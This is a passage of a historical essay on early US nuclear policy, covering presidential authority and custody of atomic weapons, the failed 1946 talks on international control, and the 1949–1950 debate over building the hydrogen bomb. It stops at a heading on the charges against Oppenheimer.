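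Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had given orders to stop. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who recorded that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Before Hiroshima, Truman had written in his own diary that the targets were military. The destruction of two cities evidently changed his view. No scientist's appeal is known to have reached him between that diary entry and the order to stop.

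Truman's order of 10 August rested on his authority as commander-in-chief and required no statute or civilian agency. The Army obeyed it, even though the Army held all the bombs. But for the next three years, nobody wrote down who could order an atomic attack or in what circumstances.

### The custody dispute of 1948

Custody, meaning physical and legal possession of the weapons, was a separate question. The AEC held them, but the Act let the President direct it to hand them over to the military for whatever purpose he thought national defence required. When Truman assigned all the bombs to the AEC in 1947, the armed forces were shocked. Under the secrecy rules, officers could not look at a bomb casing without a full FBI investigation. AEC custody made little practical difference at first, because in 1947 the country had fissile material for thirteen bombs but none ready to use, and preparing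 an attack would have taken weeks.

The dispute became urgent in 1948. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February, and early that summer the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. In extracts from his history *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) describes how the Military Liaison Committee pressed the AEC to justify keeping the weapons. The AEC gave mostly technical reasons, saying that the bombs were hard to maintain and that the armed forces lacked the training and facilities. Privately, Lilienthal also thought the military was far too eager to use the bombs.

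In May 1948 Royall, who had helped draft the War Department's bill and was now Secretary of the Army, pointed out that the government had no firm policy on atomic war. He asked who would order an attack, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do so themselves.

On 21 July 1948 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, formally asked Truman to transfer the whole stockpile. The first argument listed in *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (National Security Archive, 1948), a record of the meeting, is that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should have custody of it. Forrestal also warned that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that the armed forces needed practice in handling the weapons. Lilienthal replied that the choice was about civilian control as well as technical skill, and left the decision to Truman. According to his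 diary (National Security Archive, 1948), he also pointed to the provision that let the President transfer weapons, and said the AEC could hand them over effectively if Truman declared that an emergency required it.

Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, then complained mockingly about a scientist he had met at Los Alamos. The man had told him that the law did not allow the military to have the bomb, and Symington suspected that he did not want anyone to use it either. "I don't either," Truman answered, adding that the country should not use it unless it absolutely had to. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said, explaining that it killed women, children and unarmed people.

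Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request. In a public statement on 24 July (Truman Library, 1948), he described custody of atomic weapons as a proper function of the civil authorities.

Truman was less willing to limit his own choices. The National Security Council answered Royall in a secret paper, NSC-30, which Truman tacitly approved in September 1948. NSC-30 left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the President, "when he considers such decision to be required". It deliberately stated no conditions, on the grounds that the slightest Soviet doubt about American willingness to use the bomb could invite aggression. Wellerstein calls NSC-30 the first official document to establish the President's sole authority, which had existed informally since August 1945. A few days after approving the paper, Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never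 have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary.

### From civilian to military custody

Truman's refusal did not last long. Less than two years later, with the Soviet Union now an atomic power, the armed forces began to acquire the weapons gradually. Wellerstein traces the main steps:

- **June 1950:** Two weeks before the Korean War begins, Truman lets the armed forces keep 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear material, for training.
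- **April 1951:** He transfers a small number of complete weapons for stationing on Guam, without consulting the AEC first.
- **September 1952:** He agrees that the Defense Department will hold all weapons kept abroad and any that it needs at home. The President keeps full authority over their use.
- **1953–1959:** President Dwight Eisenhower transfers many more, eventually including the most powerful hydrogen bombs deployed abroad.

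The AEC held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 weapons when Eisenhower took office in 1953, but by the time he left in 1961, the armed forces controlled 90 per cent of about 18,000. Technology contributed to the change, because early bombs had a removable nuclear core that the AEC could keep separately, while later ones had sealed cores. Wellerstein warns against overstating technology's role, because engineers could have kept the cores separate if the government had still cared about civilian custody.

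None of this required a new law. One sentence in the 1946 Act allowed the President to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and that was enough authority to transfer almost the whole stockpile. The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, notes that when Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it left the provisions on making and holding weapons largely unchanged.

The President kept the authority to use nuclear weapons, but he could delegate it. In 1957 Eisenhower issued directives that allowed field commanders to use them in certain situations without his explicit approval. Wellerstein wrote in 2012 that the armed forces owned more or less the entire stockpile and that the President had to authorise any use explicitly.

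### Did the Act limit use?

The Act contains nothing about using nuclear weapons, though people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to launch them. It also gave nobody the means to stop a president who wanted to use them. The AEC had to deliver weapons when he directed it to, and he needed no vote in Congress. A commissioner who refused would presumably have risked removal for neglect of duty. Truman had to approve weapons production at least once a year, which gave him more control over the stockpile but did not limit what he did with it.

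The Act did restrain the armed forces for several years. During the Berlin blockade, no commander could have obtained a bomb without going through civilians who were reluctant to hand one over. Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to be wary, and that a more casual attitude to atomic attack could have been disastrous. The AEC's custody of the bombs also meant that Forrestal had to make his request in front of Lilienthal, so Truman heard the case against it.

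This restraint probably did not depend on the Act, though. Truman had stopped the bombing in August 1945 while the Army held every weapon. Later presidents kept their authority over use after the armed forces had taken custody of most of the stockpile, except where Eisenhower chose to delegate it. The Act mainly changed which part of the state held the bomb. Civilian custody added delay and a second opinion, and it lasted only as long as presidents wanted it to.

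The scientists had never asked Congress to forbid the government to use the bomb. They expected an international agreement to set that limit, and the Act's treaty provision would have given such an agreement priority over the rest of the Act.

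## The campaign for international control, 1945–1946

Within months of Hiroshima, the United States took up the idea of international control, which meant placing dangerous atomic activities under a body with authority over national governments. Oppenheimer supplied much of the plan the government presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and by early 1947 the talks had effectively failed.

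On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They argued that the bomb brought destruction on a new scale, that there was no adequate military defence against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Franck's committee had made the same points to Stimson's office that June. The Soviet Union joined the call in December, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the American AEC, to propose safeguards.

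James Byrnes, who had rebuffed Szilard in May 1945, was now Secretary of State and needed an American position on international control. He appointed a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, with Bush, Conant and Groves among its members. The committee recruited five consultants to do most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that ran dams and power stations. The others were Oppenheimer and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished their work in less than eight weeks.

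### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first considered a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, with inspectors to enforce it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that this offered no prospect of security. A country needs largely the same mines, plants and skills to fuel a power station as to build a bomb, so if governments owned the plants, inspectors would have to judge what those governments intended to do with the product.

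The consultants thought relying on inspectors would be impossible in practice. One large plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. They would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. Able people would not want the job, because it offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

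The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run all the plants that could make bomb material, and have sole charge of research on atomic explosives. It would be illegal for anyone else to do any of these things, for any purpose. An inspector who found a government mining uranium would not need to find out why, because the mine itself would be a violation.

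The Authority would do most of its inspection through its own work. Its geologists would survey the world for ore, and its engineers would advise the operators of national reactors and see what they were doing. If the Authority suspected secret work somewhere it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access.

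The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium was useful for bombs only in combination with it. Rich uranium deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited number of places to watch. Barnard and colleagues claimed that nobody could hide a whole bomb programme, from mine to weapon, if it was large enough to be a threat. This was optimistic, since the Manhattan Project had stayed hidden from almost all of Congress, although it had not faced foreign geologists with a right of access.

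### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could be subtly altered to do so. These were obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium of the right quality, and turning this material into weapons. They defined an activity as safe if, with minimal supervision, it physically could not contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted.

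| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Turns the material into weapons |
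| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | Contributes nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe if supervised | Diverting the fuel to weapons might take two or three years |

Governments and private firms could carry out the safe activities under licence from the Authority. Only the Authority's plants could produce the fuel for safe reactors. Because those plants would also generate power, the consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly. They expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge advanced, and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it.

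"Denatured" fuel contained an added substance that made it useless for bombs but left it usable in reactors. Franck's committee had suggested something similar. The consultants acknowledged that a country could remove the substance, though only with complex plants and considerable skill. Newspaper readers may have missed this qualification. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946), a press release of 9 April, announced that Groves had convened leading project scientists after public questions about how much safety denaturing provided. If denaturing provided less safety than the consultants thought, the large power reactors belonged among the dangerous activities.

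### How a seizure would give warning

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country hosting them. The consultants thought UN guards would be little more than a token, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles across many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, everyone would know at once, and the other governments would have similar plants within their own borders. They could then take countermeasures, alone or together.

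The plan therefore aimed to prevent a surprise attack, although it did not make atomic war impossible. Any country that wanted a bomb would have to begin with an obvious act, such as seizing a plant, and would then need time to build the bomb. In June the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, estimated that this would take twelve months after the seizure, or less if the country had prepared secretly.

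According to Atomic Archive, Oppenheimer was mainly responsible for shaping the report. He was the only physicist among the five consultants, so he was best placed to explain the facts on which the plan was built. The consultants also drew on two earlier secret studies he had helped write, one on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and the other on which secrets the government could safely release. But the proposed public authority, which would develop atomic energy as well as police it, resembled Lilienthal's Tennessee Valley Authority. The five men wrote that they had started with very different views and agreed after studying the facts for about a month.

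In 1944 Bush and Conant had recommended an international body with access to every plant, and they now signed a letter endorsing this stronger version, as did Groves. The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946 as a basis for discussion, but the government had not adopted it as policy.

### American bombs during the transition

The Authority could not take over everything at once. The consultants thought it had to begin with the raw materials, because nothing else would be safe until it controlled them. They left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation. They wrote that the timing of each step might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

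The United States would have to release some secrets early, since other governments could not judge a plan they did not understand. Acheson's committee estimated that this information might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Details of how to build a bomb could wait until the last stage. The United States would have to stop making bombs eventually, but the committee said the plan did not require this when the talks opened, or even when the Authority started work.

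Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position because its plants and bombs would be on its own soil. Soviet officials could read this assurance too. If the plan collapsed, they would have opened their territory to foreign surveyors and given up their uranium while the United States still had the bomb.

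### What Baruch added

In March 1946 Truman appointed Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to represent the United States on the UN commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June. He opened his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead".

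Baruch kept the international authority, the distinction between dangerous and safe activities, and the wide distribution of plants. He was a little vaguer about ownership, referring to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He also warned that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

His main addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties for five offences:

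- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto any punishment. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He limited this demand to atomic energy and argued that a bomb would leave no time for long debate.

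He also said publicly that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once a control system was working, the participating countries had renounced the bomb, and the punishments were in place. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had allowed the same order of events, but it was now a condition of the American offer.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June. Smith (1946), reporting from the American embassy in Moscow, summarised his proposal as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946) would have required governments to destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Gromyko also said that nobody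 could keep the secret of producing atomic energy indefinitely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (N.Z. Press Association).

| Question | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities? | An international authority, through ownership or leases | An international authority, through ownership or managerial control | National governments, under a ban on weapons |
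| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a stage left open | After control is working and punishments are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How does anyone detect cheating? | Any unauthorised mine or plant is a violation | The same | No international inspection at first |
| Who responds to a violation? | Other countries, alone or together | All parties, under penalties without a veto | The Security Council, with a veto |

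Gromyko defended the proposal in a closed committee meeting at the end of July. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he denied that the Soviet Union wanted each country to punish only its own violators and said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary. The Soviet Union, however, could veto any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also considered inspection greatly overrated and said that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

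The Soviet position moved a little in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's personal files between him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria urging a more active stance. He thought the Soviet case was weak because it seemed to reject the whole idea of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November Molotov proposed adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved this two days later.

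Molotov described the change to Stalin as a reply to American criticism. Inspection within the Security Council system also left in place the veto and national ownership of the plants, and the American consultants considered national ownership the root of the problem. In a speech on 29 October, Molotov had condemned Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own "and perhaps something else".

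### The tests at Bikini

The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific during the talks, on 1 July and 25 July. The first test came less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. The armed forces wanted to learn what the weapon did to ships, and had begun planning the tests months before Baruch presented his proposal. The tests were consistent with both American plans, neither of which required the United States to stop making or testing bombs during the talks.

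The timing of the tests hurt the American case. Gromyko was asking for an immediate ban, while the United States was asking other countries to trust that it would eventually disarm and was using up scarce bombs to learn more about the weapon. The tests gave Soviet diplomats an easy way to question American sincerity, though they cannot have caused the Soviet bomb programme, which was already under way.

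### The vote in the UN commission

Baruch pressed for a decision, and on 5 December he submitted proposals for the commission's final report. Gromyko sent the proposed findings to Moscow in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946). According to these findings, outlawing the bomb was an essential part of any system of control, but a ban by itself could not protect countries that obeyed it from those that cheated.

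The commission voted on 30 December, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Some accounts give 31 December, the date of the letter that sent the report to the UN Security Council. According to a news report from the day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again demanded an early treaty banning atomic weapons that morning, while the commission's report put the ban inside a comprehensive treaty on control.

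The vote did not put the plan into effect, because the Security Council had to approve it and the Soviet Union had a veto there. In March 1947 the Council returned the matter to the commission. Wu's (1972) chronology in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, shows how slowly the effort ended. The commission produced a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted a stalemate. The negotiators suspended their talks in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

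### The scientists' public campaign

While the diplomats negotiated, American scientists tried to persuade the public that international control was the only protection against the bomb. In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists sponsored *One World or None*, an essay collection edited by Dexter Masters and Katharine Way. Bohr wrote the foreword, and the contributors included Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard. Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what one bomb would do to New York. Morrison had also served on the technical committee that advised Lilienthal's group on inspection. A short film with the same title came out that year.

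The campaign needed money, so in the spring of 1946 Einstein and Szilard set up the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Einstein was chairman, and Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes, was vice-chairman. About half of its eight trustees had worked directly on the Manhattan Project. The committee aimed to raise $1 million, mostly for other organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists, the National Committee on Atomic Information and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its members also gave lecture tours, and the programmes it paid for encouraged support for the Baruch Plan.

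The committee published a list of statements that it said all scientists accepted. According to the list, atomic bombs could now be made cheaply and in large numbers, there was no defence against them, and other countries could discover the secret for themselves. The committee also stated that preparing for atomic war was futile, that the next war would destroy civilisation, and that the only solution was international control and, in the end, the abolition of war.

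Some of these statements were unsound. The United States had material for very few bombs in 1947, though this was secret and few of the committee's readers could have known it. The last statement was a political judgement, which technical knowledge could not settle. Teller's objection to Szilard's petition, that building the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide, also applied here.

As the UN talks stalled, Einstein came to believe that controlling atomic energy was not enough and that the world needed a common government. He said so in an open letter to the UN General Assembly in October 1947. This made the committee's goal even harder to reach. By the end of 1948, its members had concluded that educating the public about atomic energy was a long-term task that an emergency committee could not complete.

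The committee became inactive and closed in 1951. SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*, a library catalogue entry, dates the end to September, when the trustees met at Einstein's home. The committee formally dissolved in October. Einstein and Szilard wanted to give the remaining money to the Quakers, whom Einstein admired for their long record of looking beyond national interests, but it went to the *Bulletin*.

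The campaign used the methods that had worked in Congress a few months earlier, but these could influence only the American side of the negotiation. American voters could press Truman and their senators. Stalin faced no comparable public pressure, and Soviet scientists such as Skobeltsyn could only write privately to his ministers. American scientists had helped make international control official US policy, but they had no way to make it acceptable in Moscow.

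### Explanations of the failure

One explanation for the deadlock is that Baruch, by attacking the veto, gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse. The veto was its main protection in a United Nations where it was usually outnumbered, and OSTI lists Soviet unwillingness to give it up among the causes. Baruch gained little from the attack, because if a great power had seized the Authority's plants, the others could have punished it only by war or the threat of war, which did not need a unanimous vote. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had relied on warning of a seizure and left each country free to respond.

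But the Soviet Union objected to much more than the rule on the veto. It wanted weapons banned before any system of control existed, and it wanted governments to keep their atomic industries. Both demands conflicted with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report as much as with Baruch's plan. The two plans also set out much the same order for American disarmament. In November 1948, long after Baruch had left the talks, a draft directive for the Soviet delegation still rejected quotas on atomic production unless a ban on weapons came first. Baruch made agreement less likely, but the talks would probably have failed even without his additions.

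Stalin's plans are a stronger explanation. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center points out that he and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully, but this does not show they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The two men wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly, so they had reason to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative. The cables fit this reading because they are mostly about wording and tactics.

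Forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. In his view, Stalin also knew that Truman meant to keep American atomic weapons. This is a late recollection, published in a book by Gromyko's son, but Gromyko had conducted the negotiations and had no obvious reason to make his own proposals look insincere.

The American record largely supports that remark. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and according to OSTI it refused to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Wu likewise says the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for large numbers of troops. During the talks, the government continued to make bombs, and Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that kept nearly all information about them secret. Truman may have been sincere in offering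 to disarm once the process was complete, but he accepted no risk at the start.

Verification made these positions hard to reconcile. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The American plans would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign surveyors and managers before the United States gave up anything it could not quickly replace. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Better inspection could have reduced the risk of going first but not removed it.

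The version of the plan with the best chance would probably have kept the international authority, left the veto in place, and stopped American bomb production and testing when the talks began. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report allowed for such a halt, since it left the date to the government. A halt would have tested whether the Soviet Union objected mainly to the American monopoly or to outside control. But American officials were relying on the bomb to offset Soviet troops, and Stalin could have welcomed the pause while continuing his own programme. On this evidence, no version was likely to satisfy both governments in 1946.

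It is harder to rule out an agreement two years earlier, when Bohr wanted to consult the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union were still allies then, and Stalin had not yet made the bomb a high priority, though Holloway believes he would have wanted a bomb anyway.

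## Advice against the hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949–1954

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and raised the question of whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. This time some scientists were official advisers, as members of the General Advisory Committee that the Atomic Energy Act had created. In October 1949 the eight members who met, with Oppenheimer as chairman, advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb. Truman overruled them three months later. In 1954 a security board cited Oppenheimer's conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason to deny him access to secret information.

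### The question put to the committee

By law, the committee advised the AEC "on scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). The President appointed its members, who could read secret papers and question generals. But the AEC did not have to follow their advice, and their duties under the Act did not include advising on whether a weapon ought to exist.

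The hydrogen bomb, which the scientists called the "Super", would get most of its energy by fusing atoms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An ordinary atomic bomb would ignite it. Edward Teller had promoted the idea since the war. According to Time's *A Matter of Energy*, Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, concluded from the Soviet test that the United States had to start building the Super on a "crash" basis.

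The AEC asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort at once. The members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the AEC's intelligence officer and George Kennan of the State Department. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it.

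### The advice of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. It began its report by calling for more fissile material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosters", which used a little fusion fuel to strengthen a fission bomb. It also told the AEC not to dismiss new plants just because they were expensive.

The committee said the Super would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, to help ignite the deuterium. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build a bomb and explode it. The members nonetheless thought that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make the explosion larger. Only the need to deliver the bomb limited its size, and a ship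 could carry a much larger one than an aircraft.

The Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area destroyed by blast grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy. Several smaller bombs could therefore do similar damage with much less total energy. The committee could not tell whether the Super would be cheaper than smaller bombs per square mile destroyed.

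All eight members hoped that the country could avoid developing the weapon, and agreed that an all-out commitment would be wrong at that time. They also wanted the government to declassify enough information about the weapon to make a public statement of policy. They differed over how firmly the United States should commit itself not to build it.

Oppenheimer, James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith signed the majority annex. They wrote that using the Super would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought it should never be produced, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the American stock of atomic bombs could inflict comparable damage in return. They doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and hoped that American restraint would set an example and place some limit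 on total war.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that condemned the weapon more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to tell the public that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and at the same time to invite other countries to join a solemn pledge not to build such weapons.

The pledge did not depend on foreign inspectors, so it avoided the main obstacle of 1946. Fermi and Rabi thought that American instruments would very probably detect a test by another country, and a country could not be confident of its weapon without a test. The United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs. But the warning would come only after the other country had done years of secret work.

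Officials at the time read this annex as making American restraint conditional on a Soviet promise, and the committee's own report attributed that position to some members. The annex itself is less clear, because it presents the pledge as accompanying the moral declaration and does not specify what the United States should do if Moscow refused.

### The AEC divides

The AEC usually decided which weapons to develop, but it sent the hydrogen bomb question to Truman because the consequences were so large. In November, Lilienthal gave him the views of the five commissioners, who had split three to two (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The table lists their views alongside the other formal advice.

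| Adviser | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the advisory committee | Never produce the weapon | Its dangers outweighed any military advantage |
| Fermi and Rabi | Declare the work wrong and seek a pledge from all countries | The weapon was evil in itself |
| Commissioners Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Do not develop it at this time, and say so publicly | It did not fit the country's programme for peace or its long-term security |
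| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow secretly; if that failed, develop it if the Defense Department agreed | Dean feared giving the Soviet Union a monopoly |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it would work | Sole Soviet possession would be intolerable |

Lilienthal thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons and that the Super would strengthen their false confidence in them. Henry Smyth, author of the Smyth Report, argued that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He believed the Soviet test had made the Baruch Plan obsolete and wanted new negotiations, though he admitted that he had no special competence in such matters.

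The commissioners also doubted that an all-out programme would get the support it needed from scientists unless leading scientists accepted the policy behind it. Scientists might have used this need for their support to influence the policy, but they never did so collectively. After Truman's decision Fermi worked on the weapon at Los Alamos for a time, and Hans Bethe, who had at first declined, later joined the work.

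### The case for building it

Strauss argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the United States had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", and that it was unwise to renounce a weapon an enemy could be expected to have. He recommended development at the highest priority, subject to the Defense Department's view of the weapon's military value and the State Department's advice on diplomacy. Teller feared that Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Ernest Lawrence, who had served on the Scientific Panel in 1945, also lobbied for the programme.

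On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that the country could not plan its defence without knowing whether a thermonuclear explosion was possible. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the Chiefs thought the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by suggesting strategic policy. The scientists' legal remit was technical, but the AEC had asked them whether to start the programme, which they could not answer from technical facts alone.

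Both sides thought the Soviet Union might build the weapon, but they disagreed about what American restraint would achieve. The committee's majority hoped it would influence world opinion and limit future wars, while Gordon Dean thought it would have no good effect on the Kremlin and would alarm allies in Western Europe. Dean also argued that Soviet leaders might put off an aggressive war if they knew that one American bomb could obliterate Moscow.

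In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a weapons laboratory, judged the committee's opposition basically correct. Later tests partly support him. In November 1952 the United States exploded a fission bomb equal to about 500,000 tons of TNT, slightly more powerful than the first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested the following August. So for a while the United States could have matched Soviet explosive power without the Super. But the Soviet Union tested a true multi-megaton design at reduced power in 1955, well within the decade the committee had thought it might need. American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet program. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

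### Truman's decision

According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman apparently first heard of the Super only in early October 1949. Congress soon pressed him to build it. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sided with the scientists against the May–Johnson bill, now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in favour of the weapon. Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the defeated bill, revealed the project publicly, increasing the pressure for a quick decision. Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military establishment.

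Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal to advise him. Acheson had worked with Oppenheimer and Lilienthal on international control in 1946, and he listened at length to both of them and to Conant. Gordon Arneson, the former Interim Committee secretary who was now on Acheson's staff, recalled in his Truman Library interview that Acheson "was not persuaded" and that the four State Department officials who handled the question saw no real choice.

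In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Arneson recalled that after one long conversation with Oppenheimer, Acheson said he had not understood the argument and asked how anyone could expect "a paranoid adversary to disarm by example". Arneson also said that Lilienthal wanted the government to review its whole foreign and military policy before deciding, and that Acheson liked the idea but thought there was no time to do the review first. Arneson's paper therefore recommended working towards a test during the review and waiting for the test results before making decisions about production.

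Arneson remembered the paper passing through the special committee in about fifteen minutes. Lilienthal's journal describes a much longer discussion on the morning of 31 January 1950, in which he set out his objections. The committee's three members then went to see Truman. By the usual account, that meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman cut Lilienthal short, asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and decided to go ahead when told that they could. Arneson suspected that Truman had made up his mind much earlier, which would explain why the meeting was so short.

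In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His letter to Lilienthal the same day was more specific. NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) describes an order to determine whether the weapon was feasible, at a scale and pace that the AEC and the Defense Department would set jointly. Truman also restricted further official information about it. The public got his brief announcement instead of the explanation the committee had wanted of why the country would not build the weapon.

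Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to a British interrogator a week earlier that he had spied for the Soviet Union. The police arrested him on 2 February, and the public learned of the case the next day. HISTORY.com's *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) lists the discovery of his spying among the events behind Truman's decision, but the discovery better explains what Truman did next. Fuchs had attended wartime discussions of the Super, so officials feared that the Soviet programme was ahead of schedule. In early March, Truman issued a secret order for an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books notes.

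Oppenheimer later testified that Acheson had asked him, through Conant, not to resign or make any public statement, and he did neither. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much more promising design. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build the weapon, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. At his hearing he called the new design "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. The United States tested the design in November 1952.

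### The charges against Oppenheimer

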